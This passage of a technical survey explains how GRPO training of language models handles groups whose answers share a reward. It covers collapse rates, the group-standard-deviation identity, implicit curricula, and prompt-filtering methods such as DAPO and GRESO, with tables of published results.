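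*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* used problems chosen to avoid silent groups, in which every answer gets the same score. Before training, one of its six models, with 1.5 billion parameters, had solved each problem 30% to 50% of the time. By the formula, 0.8% to 6% of groups should be silent at those success rates, but 40% of this model's groups were. If all the problems had shared one success rate, it would have been about 11% or 89%. Training probably made many of the problems easy, and the initial success rates may have been rough estimates. Whatever the cause, choosing problems of medium difficulty at the start did not keep silent groups rare.

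The highest figure, 85%, comes from Aphale and Liu, who studied the effects of too much supervised fine-tuning, a stage usually done before reinforcement learning in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They fine-tuned versions of a three-billion-parameter coding model for 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the same 5,000 problems, then trained each version with GRPO in groups of eight. Before GRPO, the version with the most fine-tuning was the best, solving 18.7% of problems in one attempt against 15.1% for the version with the least. GRPO reversed the order. The longest-tuned version peaked at a 48% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts, and the shortest-tuned one at 81%.

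By step 200, the longest-tuned version's success rate on a single attempt had fallen to 2%. The 85% figure is the chance that all eight answers in a group fail at that rate (0.98⁸), calculated rather than counted from the training log. Because the 2% is an average over 40 evaluation problems, Jensen's inequality implies that every answer would get the same score in at least 85% of groups on those problems. The rate on the training problems may have been different.

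A second coding model, with 6.7 billion parameters, solved 35% to 41% of problems before GRPO. At those rates, the formula gives identical scores in at most about 3% of groups, and all versions of the model improved slightly. But identical scores cannot be the whole explanation. In another run, Aphale and Liu changed the fine-tuning so that the smaller model spread its probability over more tokens. That version started with a success rate of 60%, for which the formula gives identical scores in less than 2% of groups, yet it did worst of all. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts peaked at 21%.

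### The collapse rate as a warning sign

He et al. propose tracking, during training, how often every answer in a group gets the same score. Their Advantage Collapse Rate is the share of groups in a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation below 10⁻⁶. (They write of collapsed batches, but their definition counts groups.) The trainer already computes these standard deviations, so the measure adds almost no computation. They also use the rate to decide when to add made-up "virtual" rewards to groups with identical scores.

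*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* tests whether the share of groups in which every answer gets the same score, averaged over the first 100 training steps, predicts final accuracy on a standard set of competition problems. Across 245 training runs, covering five model sizes, seven levels of difficulty and seven group sizes, this early rate explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. In the fitted line, an early rate ten percentage points higher goes with a final accuracy about three points lower.

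Much of this correlation may come from pooling models of different sizes. A small model fails more often, so it produces more all-wrong groups, and it would also finish with a lower accuracy if silence did no harm at all. The comparisons that change one setting at a time are less tidy:

| Setting | Early collapse rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 72% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 73% | 52.0% |
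| 7 billion parameters | 15% | 60.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | 36% | 65.0% |
| Temperature 0.1 | 46% | 63.5% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 5% | 54.0% |
| Groups of two | 52% | 51.0% |
| Groups of three | 34% | 58.7% |
| Groups of eight | 15% | 59.0% |

The two smallest models had almost the same collapse rate but finished 18 points apart. At a high temperature, which makes the model pick its tokens more randomly, hardly any groups had identical scores, yet the result was worse. A high temperature makes a model fail some attempts at problems it can solve. This produces groups with mixed scores, but the model may not learn much from them. Group size fits the theory better, though nearly all the gain came from going from two answers to three.

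The collapse rate is still useful for spotting wasted computation. It seems most trustworthy as a forecast when comparing runs of the same model at the same temperature. However, it combines all-wrong groups, which call for easier problems, with all-correct groups, which call for harder ones, so a rate of 60% doesn't show which change a run needs. Nie and colleagues' log is more informative because it counts the two separately.

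When rewards can take many values, exact ties are rare, so the collapse rate may be close to zero even if the answers are practically equivalent. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phone screens, therefore measures the share of answers whose advantage is smaller than 0.1 in size. Under plain GRPO, advantages clustered closer to zero as training went on, and the groups with the least variation in reward were mostly those with an average reward near 1. This measure still misses groups in which standardisation has enlarged tiny differences in reward. For example, in the group with safety scores from 0.500 to 0.503, every advantage is at least 0.45 in size.

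### Mixed groups with nothing to teach

Many developers add a small reward for format, such as putting the final answer in a box. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, but five of them use the box and earn 0.1. The group now counts as mixed. The standardised advantages are +0.77 for the five and −1.29 for the three, exactly as if five answers had been correct and three wrong. The model learns to use the box, which may be worth learning once, but the update contains no information about the mathematics. Aphale and Liu left format rewards out of their experiments to avoid masking the signal about the model's ability.

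A judge that makes random mistakes has a similar effect. If it passes 5% of wrong answers, about a third of all-wrong groups of eight will contain at least one false pass. A lone false pass gets a standardised advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Random mistakes favour no particular answer, so their effects cancel on average and add only noise. If the judge is more easily fooled by some wrong answers, such as confident ones, the effects add up and the model learns to sound confident. A judge that grades on a fine scale almost never gives two answers the same score, so its groups look mixed whether or not the differences mean anything.

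Graded rewards can also provide real contrast between answers when a checker verifies each part of the grade. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepared a chain of sub-questions for each training problem, with answers that the model never saw. If fewer than half of a group's answers were correct, the model tried the problem again with the sub-questions included and could earn partial credit. A sub-answer counted only if all the earlier ones were right, so the model could not earn credit by guessing a later step. Two attempts with wrong final answers then get different rewards if one got further through the chain.

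An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 65.9% on four mathematics and science tests, compared with 55.8% for GRPO with rewards for the final answer alone. The extra contrast may not account for all of that gain, because the sub-questions also guided the model towards solutions during training and the program sampled the hard problems a second time.

### Why a silent prompt can still change

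When every answer in a group gets the same score, the reward pushes no answer up or down, but the model's behaviour on that prompt can still change. Xin points out that the KL penalty, if the trainer uses one, still applies when the advantage is zero. On a prompt the model always gets right, the penalty pulls its answers back towards those of the reference model. If the reference model sometimes fails on that prompt, mistakes may return until the groups are mixed again and the reward takes effect. However, He and colleagues and Aphale and Liu set the penalty to zero in their main experiments. When Aphale and Liu added a small penalty, it did not make up for the missing reward signal. The peak chance of success in ten attempts fell from 82% to 68% for the version tuned most briefly and from 53% to 46% for the version tuned longest, in a single run of each.

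All prompts share the same parameters, so an update from groups with mixed scores also changes the model's answers to prompts whose answers all got the same score. This often helps, as when a model learns on one problem to finish within the token limit and then does so on the rest, but it can also make answers worse. Between steps 50 and 200, the single-attempt success rate of the version Aphale and Liu tuned longest fell from 8.5% to 2%. By the formula, about half the groups already have identical scores at 8.5%, and those groups cannot have lowered the success rate. Aphale and Liu suggest that momentum (the part of each update carried over from earlier ones) and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) reduced the model's ability, but updates from the remaining mixed groups could also have done so.

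## Which prompts teach most, and how that shifts as the model improves

A prompt moves the model most when its answers split evenly between right and wrong. This follows from Bay and Yearick's formula for the update from a mixed group. When k of the group's G answers are correct, the formula's first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The standardised advantage is (1 − k/G)/σ for each correct answer and −(k/G)/σ for each wrong one.

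The update is the average over the group of advantage times score (the gradient of the answer's log-probability). Correct answers make up a share k/G of the group, so they contribute (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ times their average score. Wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − k/G and contribute the same coefficient with a minus sign. Since (k/G)(1 − k/G) is σ², the coefficient is σ²/σ, and

update = σ × (average score of the correct answers − average score of the wrong ones)

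Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. It is exact for any mixed group and any number of parameters, provided the answers come from the current model and we leave out clipping and the KL penalty. The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, and σ scales its length. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its coefficient is σ².

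| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO (σ) | Dr. GRPO (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

An even split has 1.5 times the coefficient of a single success under GRPO, and 2.3 times under Dr. GRPO.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a widely used variant from 2025, keeps GRPO's division by σ and discards groups where σ is zero. It samples more prompts than it needs to fill the batch with mixed groups. Because the replacements come from other prompts, each prompt's share of the total update stays the same on average. A prompt gains weight only if the trainer redraws answers to that same prompt until it gets a mixed group.

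### What each method maximises

The identity describes one group, so we average over all the groups a prompt might produce to find what a method maximises in the long run. The average score is ∇p/p for a correct answer and −∇p/(1 − p) for a wrong one, so the bracket averages ∇p/(p(1 − p)), whatever k is.

For Dr. GRPO, the average update is the true gradient ∇p times (G − 1)/G, so, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) notes, it maximises the success rate p, averaged over prompts. For GRPO with very large groups, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), and the average update becomes

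∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, as Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng showed in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025). Statisticians have long used this function, the arcsine transform, because after the transform an observed proportion has roughly the same sampling variance whatever its true value. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) makes the same connection and notes that the formula assumes the true mean and standard deviation, whereas GRPO estimates them from each group.

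Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.19 to 2 arcsin √p, while raising it from 50% to 55% adds 0.10. The two gains are equal under Dr. GRPO's objective. Liu and colleagues called this extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts a question-level difficulty bias. They pointed out that reinforcement learning usually standardises advantages over the whole batch, which rescales every prompt by the same factor, whereas GRPO uses a different divisor for each prompt.

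The bias is much milder in groups of ordinary size. The table gives the weight each method puts on a small rise in p, calculated from Bay and Yearick's exact average for finite groups. Only the ratios within a column matter, because scaling a whole column has the same effect as changing the step size.

| Success rate p | Dr. GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
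| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.88 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.88 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.88 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

With very large groups, a prompt the model solves 1% of the time has five times the weight of one it solves 50% of the time. With groups of eight, it has only 1.4 times the weight, and making the prompt even harder barely increases its weight, which levels off at √7, or about 2.65.

For a single prompt, both objectives rise whenever p rises. Davis and Recht (2025) derived GRPO's objective for finite groups and reached the same conclusion in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* The choice of method matters when an update that helps one prompt may harm another.

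GRPO gives extra weight to extreme prompts, yet its update is largest for an even split because ∇p is usually small when p is near 0 or 1. In the one-parameter model, for example, ∇p equals p(1 − p). The average update is then proportional to p(1 − p) under Dr. GRPO and, for large groups, to √(p(1 − p)) under GRPO. Both peak at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.05 Dr. GRPO's update is 19% of its peak and GRPO's is 44%.

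Bay and Yearick applied these two formulas to the problems in Big-Math. Problems with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 account for 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Problems with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 account for 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO. These figures assume very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, problems below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 14.3% of the update under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO.

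The simulation had 6,000 artificial prompts, each with its own parameter and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. A version that redrew every group whose answers all got the same reward was faster still, but needed 3.5 times as many answers. Some of GRPO's lead may reflect longer steps, since its steps scale with σ and Dr. GRPO's with σ², which is at most half as large. The simulation also leaves out competition between prompts, where the two objectives should differ most, because the artificial prompts share no parameters.

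On real models the choice seems to matter little. In *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, using groups of eight. Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests was 13.5% with GRPO and 13.9% with Dr. GRPO for the smallest model, 39.1% and 38.6% for the next, and 44.6% and 44.7% for the largest. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of σ. Differences this small are about what we would expect given the mild weights at G = 8.

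### A bias that appears only in mixed groups

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* reports a bias only for mixed groups, so its result does not contradict the claim that mean-centring gives the right update on average. The ideal advantage is an answer's reward minus p. In mixed groups, the advantage is on average lower than this when p is below one half and higher when p is above one half. If p is below 1/G, the advantage is always too low, because a mixed group contains at least one correct answer and so has a mean of at least 1/G. The paper concludes that training undervalues correct answers to hard prompts and penalises wrong answers to easy prompts too lightly.

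Over all groups, including silent ones, the error averages zero, as the paper also states. For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Answer | Ideal advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.900 | +0.788 | +0.788 |
| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.0875 |

Averaged over all groups, correct and wrong answers both have exactly seven eighths of the ideal advantage. This is the factor (G − 1)/G again, which is the same for every prompt. A correct answer falls short of the ideal because its own reward raises the group mean, on easy prompts as well as hard ones. Mixed groups penalise wrong answers too heavily, and silent groups offset this by not penalising them at all. The bias appears only when we look at just the groups that produce an update, and it doesn't push the average update in a wrong direction.

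The paper's remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting, tracks the model's success rate across recent batches and uses it to give hard prompts more weight and easy ones less. Adding it to GRPO and several variants improved results on five mathematics tests. The mean-centred update needs no correction on average, so these gains are better evidence that extra weight on hard prompts helped than that the method fixed an error. The paper also proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias in mixed groups.

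### An easy-to-hard order without a schedule

The prompts that teach most change during training because success rates change. A group usually gives no learning signal when the success rate p is near 0 or 1, so a prompt that the model gradually masters gives little signal at first, then more, then little again. Easy prompts go through these phases earlier than hard ones, so the learning signal moves from easier to harder prompts even if the trainer draws prompts at random. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit curriculum.

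In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the average standard deviation of rewards within groups fell steadily under GRPO as the model solved more prompts. Of the prompts that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved on every attempt in its second pass through the data, 81.2% were still fully solved in the third. The rest had at least one failure, so a prompt that has stopped providing a training signal can provide one again.

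Their own method allows for success rates rising as the model improves. It samples a few answers to each prompt, then generates the remaining answers for prompts with success rates between 12.5% and 75%. This range extends further below 50% than above it because a prompt at 20% is probably moving towards the informative range, while one at 80% is probably leaving it. With 64 or 128 answers per prompt, the method reached GRPO's best accuracy, or a similar target, using between half and two thirds as many answers. With 16 per prompt, the saving ranged from almost nothing to about 30%.

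### How short problems prepare a model for long ones

An implicit curriculum does not need a group comparison. Huang and colleagues proved their results for a version of REINFORCE that subtracts no baseline. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, which multiplies each answer's score by its reward.

One study analysed a small transformer (the kind of network that underlies language models) that is given a starting state and a list of L operations to apply to it in sequence. The network can already carry out any single operation, but it must learn which one on the list comes next. It earns a reward of 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise, with no credit for correct steps along the way.

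Let Δ be the probability of the right next state minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one. It is near 0 for a network that guesses and near 1 for one that has mastered the task. Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from a small chance of lucky guesses, the success rate is close to Δ^L, and that the gradient is proportional to

Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

The gradient is tiny when Δ is small, because the network almost never completes the whole list, and it shrinks again as Δ approaches 1. If Δ were the same for lists of 5 and 45 operations, the short lists would have 68 times the gradient of the long ones at Δ = 0.9, but only 1.5 times at Δ = 0.99. In the model, Δ is lower for longer lists because the network spreads its attention over more operations, so their gradient starts out even smaller relative to that of the short lists.

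The model uses the same parameters for short and long lists, so progress on short lists also raises Δ for long ones. If the ratio between successive lengths in the training mixture is moderate, such as two or three, the model begins to succeed on the longer lists while the shorter ones still provide a useful gradient. Performance on both then improves together, which Huang and colleagues call a relay.

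If the ratio is large, the network has to become nearly perfect on the short lists before it solves any of the long ones. By then 1 − Δ is close to zero, so training on the short lists improves Δ very slowly, and accuracy on the long lists stays near zero for a long time. Once the network starts solving the long lists, it learns them quickly. The proofs show that a moderate ratio shortens each of these plateaus by a factor that grows as a power of the number of possible states.

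An experiment with a similar small network showed the same pattern. The network learned lists of 5 operations almost perfectly when trained only on those, but made little progress when trained only on lists of 15 or 45. When it trained on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45, progress on shorter lists carried over to longer ones. With a mixture of 5 and 35, success on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout.

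Huang and colleagues then trained two language models to multiply whole numbers, using GRPO with eight answers per group. They measured difficulty by the number of digits in each factor. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit problems exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps and also improved on neighbouring lengths. When the same model trained only on five-digit problems, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps.

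For this model, the researchers compared a mixture of every length from 3 to 9 digits with a mixture of only 3, 6 and 9. For a four-billion-parameter model, they compared lengths of 4, 6 and 10 with lengths of 4, 10 and 18. They report that with small gaps, accuracy on each length began to rise quickly soon after accuracy on the previous one did, and the longest length reached a non-trivial accuracy. With large gaps, accuracy plateaued for a long time and stayed at zero on the longest length.

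The comparison on the smaller model is more informative because both mixtures end at nine digits. On the larger model, the wide mixture ends at 18 digits instead of 10, and that much harder task might have stayed at zero whatever came before it.

The theory uses the exact average gradient, so it has no sampling noise and no silent groups, meaning groups whose answers all get the same reward and so provide no gradient. In a real run with groups of eight, a very small average gradient shows up as many silent groups in a row with an occasional mixed one. A plateau may therefore end earlier or later depending on when a rare success occurs. Replacing the group mean with another baseline would not remove the plateau, because ∇p itself is small.

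### What researchers have measured

Zhou, Lu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it trained with GRPO on MATH, a set of competition problems that people have sorted into five difficulty levels. Accuracy was higher on the easier levels, and the gaps between levels widened before stabilizing. They also took 100 held-out problems from each level, sampled 20 answers to each, and measured the gradient size at three points in training. The table gives the mean gradient size, with the median in brackets.

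| Training step | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 (2.40) | 5.30 (2.57) | 5.60 (2.95) |
| 60 | 2.84 (2.08) | 3.42 (2.03) | 5.06 (2.57) |
| 240 | 2.26 (2.01) | 1.95 (1.81) | 2.19 (2.08) |

The mean gradients fit an easy-to-hard order well. By step 60 the mean had almost halved on the easiest problems but hardly changed on the hardest, and by step 240 it was small on all of them. The medians fit less well, because they fell by 13% on both the easiest and the hardest problems between steps 0 and 60. The difference in the means therefore comes from a few answers with very large gradients, the largest of which was 1,723 at the start. The accuracy curves are stronger evidence for the order than the gradients are.

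The advantages changed as the formula predicts. As the model improved, most of them shrank towards zero while a few failures received large penalties.

The model also became more confident, whether its answers were right or wrong. On the hardest level, its average confidence per token rose from 0.69 to 0.86. This may slow the curriculum, because a model that concentrates on a few familiar solutions could be less likely to find a correct answer to a problem it has not yet solved.

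*A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) tracked individual problems instead of difficulty levels. During a GRPO run on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was repeatedly tested on the same 1,495 training problems, with 32 answers to each. The average success rate rose from 66% to 80%. The ranking of the problems stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.81 between the first and last tests.

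The set of medium problems, those with success rates from 37.5% to 62.5%, changed much more. Only 56 of the 270 problems that started in this range were there at the end, and the other 104 of the final 160 had moved in during training. A list of informative prompts made before training can therefore go out of date even if the order of difficulty barely changes.

Li and colleagues also report that 53% of the problems reversed direction at least once, for example by becoming easier and then harder, counting only changes of at least 12.5 percentage points. With 32 answers per test, however, the difference between two measurements of a medium problem has a standard error of 12.5 points, so chance alone would produce many such reversals over 14 tests. When they required changes of 25 points, only 5% of the problems reversed. Most problems probably followed a smoother path than the 53% suggests,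 and noise must also account for some of the movement into and out of the medium range.

### Does choosing the difficulty deliberately help?

If training moves from easy to hard by itself, an explicit schedule should add little. Zhou, Lu and colleagues tested one that went through MATH from level 1 to level 5. Average accuracy on the seven tests was 39.3%, compared with 39.1% for ordinary GRPO. Training only on level 3 gave 38.9%, and training only on level 5 gave 38.0%.

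Li and colleagues tested schedules that adapted to the model as it trained. Before each update, the program sampled eight answers to a prompt and used the prompt only if the number of correct answers fell within a chosen band. One version always used the medium band. Another moved through five overlapping bands from easier to harder, switching to the next when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving. The table shows average accuracy on the GSM8K test over three runs and the value of σ for each band.

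| Training prompts | Correct answers out of 8 | σ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no selection | any | 0 to 0.50 | 64.44% |
| All, ordered by initial difficulty | any | 0 to 0.50 | 65.22% |
| Medium band only | 3 to 5 | 0.48 to 0.50 | 64.49% |
| Moving bands, at the moderately hard one | 2 to 4 | 0.43 to 0.50 | 65.91% |
| Moving bands, 100 updates into the hardest | 1 to 3 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 64.05% |

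The medium band has the largest σ, yet using only medium prompts was no better than using all prompts. The moderately hard band was best in all three runs, and moving on to the hardest band lowered accuracy in all three. The differences are only one to two percentage points, but the comparison if anything favours the simpler methods, because Li and colleagues reported the best test result from any point in those methods' runs, whereas they chose the checkpoint for the moderately hard band without looking at the test results.

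Differences in σ are too small to explain these results. σ indicates how large an update is, but not whether it teaches something the model will need on other problems. On prompts the model rarely solves, a larger share of the correct answers may also come from lucky guesses or faulty reasoning, and the update reinforces those too.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues gained more by changing the prompts' weights instead of their order. Their method, CoDaPO, multiplies a prompt's update by 4σ² and by the model's average confidence in its answers, then resamples the prompts with the largest weights. Because GRPO's coefficient is already σ, the new coefficient is proportional to σ³, which favours even splits more strongly than Dr. GRPO does. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose from 39.1% to 41.3% with the same total number of training steps. In a comparison on three of the tests, the 4σ² factor alone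 raised average accuracy from 30.4% to 31.3%.

CoDaPO and History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting both report gains, though CoDaPO reduces the weight of very hard prompts and the other method increases the weight of hard ones. Both methods reduce the weight of prompts the model has nearly solved. This may be what helps, but no experiment here isolates its effect.

### Where the progression stops

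An implicit curriculum needs prompts of intermediate difficulty, and the multiplication runs show what can happen without them. Length is an unusually convenient way to vary difficulty, because a long multiplication uses the same steps as a short one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, hard problems may need rare skills that easier ones never use, or may come from quite different subjects. A training set can then contain problems at every success rate from 0 to 1 without the easy ones preparing the model for the hard ones.

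A prompt with a success rate of zero has no mixed groups, so its own rewards cannot start to raise that rate. Liu and colleagues similarly note that reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never samples a correct answer. A prompt that starts at zero depends on what the model learns elsewhere. In the multiplication runs, practice on shorter problems could raise the success rate on longer ones until correct answers began to appear. Without related prompts, the trainer has to supply outside help, such as a hint.

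A prompt's difficulty also doesn't indicate its importance. If a model answers both a simple sum and a question about a drug dose correctly 99% of the time, the formulas give both prompts the same weight, even though a wrong dose could do far more harm than a wrong sum.

Multiplying all the rewards for the drug question by ten would enlarge its updates under mean-centring, but not under GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so cancels the factor of ten. To give the question more weight, a developer using GRPO would have to increase its advantages after that division or include it in training more often.

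## Prompts and behaviours that training passes over

A model can learn nothing from a prompt even when the developer gives that prompt extra weight. A rule may skip the prompt, or the right answer may be so rare that no group contains it. Every answer may share the habit the developer wants to change, or the model may already answer correctly every time. Some of these gaps come from comparing answers within a group, while others would remain with any method that learns from the model's own samples.

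### Dropping silent groups and refilling the batch

The best-known skipping rule is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025). One training step runs as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of prompts and samples G answers to each. The main run used 512 prompts and 16 answers.
2. The checker scores every answer.
3. The program discards each group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and puts the other groups in a buffer.
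4. If the buffer is not yet full, the program returns to the first step and draws new prompts for the same model.
5. Once the buffer is full, the program computes the advantages and updates the model.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filter biases training towards "a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems", because very hard and very easy prompts rarely pass it. But plain GRPO gives every answer in a discarded group an advantage of zero, so those groups would have had no influence without the filter either. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.5 and half have 0.05, with eight answers per group.

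| | Groups sampled | Mixed groups, p = 0.5 | Mixed groups, p = 0.05 | Hard prompts' share of mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 49.6 | 16.8 | 25% |
| Refilled to 100 mixed groups | 150.5 | 74.7 | 25.3 | 25% |

The same holds for any set of prompts. Let q be the chance of drawing a prompt, m the chance that its group is mixed, and u its average update when the group is mixed. Without the filter, the prompt contributes q·m·u to the average update. With refilling, it contributes q·m·u/M, where M is the share of all groups that are mixed. Since M is the same for every prompt, the average update keeps its direction and grows by a factor of 1/M, or about 1.5 in the example. *Reinforce-Ada* is right that DAPO doesn't help with hard prompts, but GRPO already concentrated on medium ones.

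The longer step may matter less than it seems, because DAPO uses AdamW. This optimiser divides each parameter's step by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying the gradient by a constant has little effect. The more lasting benefit is less noisy updates, since each one averages a full batch of mixed groups.

Adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. This was the last of five changes to GRPO and brought the largest gain. The model also reached a given score in fewer steps, but each step required generating more answers, so the comparison does not show how much the model gained per answer. *DAPO* notes that the extra sampling need not add much time, because a batch has to wait for its longest answers anyway.

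*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight did not improve accuracy, although the training objective rose. It suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a prompt and leave only worse ones. DAPO's filter keeps or drops whole groups, so it cannot do this, and the experiment may have tested a different method.

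A trainer can also drop silent groups without replacing them. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using an eight-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per prompt. They had no KL penalty, so dropping silent groups affected only the size of the update. Dividing by the number of mixed groups instead of the whole batch makes the update larger as fewer groups stay mixed. They fitted a curve to success rate against computing power and found that dropping silent groups raised the curve's ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited training.

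### Skipping prompts before the model answers

Dynamic sampling discards silent groups, those whose answers all get the same reward, but only after the model has generated the answers. If 80% of groups are silent, as *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports for late in one run, the model must write about five times as many answers to fill a batch. The paper's method, GRESO, tries to predict from a prompt's history whether its group will be silent. More than 90% of the prompts that were silent in one pass through the data had been silent in an earlier one.

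GRESO counts how many of a prompt's most recent groups in a row were silent. If that number is z, it skips the prompt with probability

1 − eᶻ

where e is an exploration rate between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0.5, a prompt with three silent groups in a row has a 12.5% chance of being sampled on its next turn. The program keeps separate rates for all-correct and all-wrong prompts. It adjusts them by one percentage point at a time, aiming for about 8% all-correct and 17% all-wrong groups among those it samples.

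Zheng and colleagues compared GRESO with dynamic sampling on three models and two training sets. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, but GRESO used between a third and 70% fewer answers. It saved the most time on a seven-billion-parameter model, reducing training from 178 hours to 88.

Unlike dynamic sampling, GRESO's rule changes the prompts' relative weights. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, there is a 29% chance that three groups of eight in a row will each have identical rewards. GRESO then mostly skips the prompt and loses some of the mixed groups it would have produced. The bias that *Reinforce-Ada* attributes to DAPO therefore describes GRESO better than DAPO. *Prompts Live on an Arc* makes the general point that the choice of prompts can change what training maximises even if the advantages stay the same. In these experiments,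 however, the lost weight did little harm to average accuracy.

Khatri and colleagues also tested a harsher rule, which permanently retires any prompt with a recorded success rate of 0.9 or more. Used alone, this rule also raised the fitted ceiling. But it discards some training signal, since 81% of groups of 16 are still mixed at a success rate of exactly 0.9. It can also retire a prompt by luck. If the record were a single group of 16, a prompt solved 80% of the time would have a 14% chance of retirement on each pass.

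Both of Khatri and colleagues' rules seem to help less when combined with other improvements. When they removed one component at a time from their final method, most versions approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. From three repeated runs, they estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02.

For agents, generating a group of attempts can take a long time even if the program chose the prompt well. *Selective Rollout* (2026) therefore tries to detect silent groups partway through and stop them. In its tests on household tasks in a text-based simulator, generating attempts took about 95% of the training time, and about 40% of groups were silent.

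### Some tasks fall silent more than others

Silent groups also change the balance between tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, Zebra logic puzzles, and ARC, in which the model infers a rule from examples. ARC produced silent groups far more often than Zebra, so it had too little influence on the updates even when training drew equally from all three tasks.

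Ramesh and colleagues warn that filtering biases the batch towards tasks with fewer silent prompts. By the calculation above, this imbalance already exists before filtering with replacement makes it visible. Suppose two tasks are sampled equally, and 80% of the first task's groups are silent but only 20% of the second's. The first task then supplies 20% of the mixed groups and the second supplies 80%, with or without the filter.

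The ratio-preserving sampler does change the balance by setting a target number of mixed groups for each task and drawing prompts from that task until it reaches the target or a retry limit. To save time, it draws more from tasks with high silence rates from the start. In the example with 80% and 20% silence, getting equal numbers of mixed groups requires sampling four times as many groups from the task with 80% silence.

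The program must also decide which task to give more weight, and the advantages don't help with this. A task the model always fails and one it always solves both produce advantages of zero, so the GRPO loss (the quantity that training minimises) can be the same for both. Ramesh and colleagues instead use the average reward, which is low for the first task and high for the second. They also consider how quickly each task is improving, because a rule based only on the lowest reward put almost all the weight on one task at a time.

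With nine tasks, the strongest setting raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO. Average accuracy fell as the emphasis on the worst task increased. On a different mixture that included mathematics and science questions, a seven-billion-parameter model reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy of 25% in 5.5 hours, compared with 13.3 hours for DAPO. The experiments changed both the task weights and the sampler, so these gains reflect the combined effect of both changes.

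### Correct answers too rare to appear

A group can be mixed and still miss the answer a developer would most like to reinforce. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often this happens. Let p be the total success rate and τ the probability of some rare kind of correct answer, such as an unusual proof. The chance that a group of G answers is mixed but contains none of that kind is

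(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that no answer is of the rare kind. The other two subtract the chance that the group is silent because its answers are all correct in the common way or all wrong.

For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the chance that a group gives a learning signal but misses the rare answer rises and then falls as group size increases. Small groups often give no signal, and large ones usually include the rare answer. The table shows this example alongside results from Plyusov and colleagues, who trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO at different group sizes. The last column gives the share of mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

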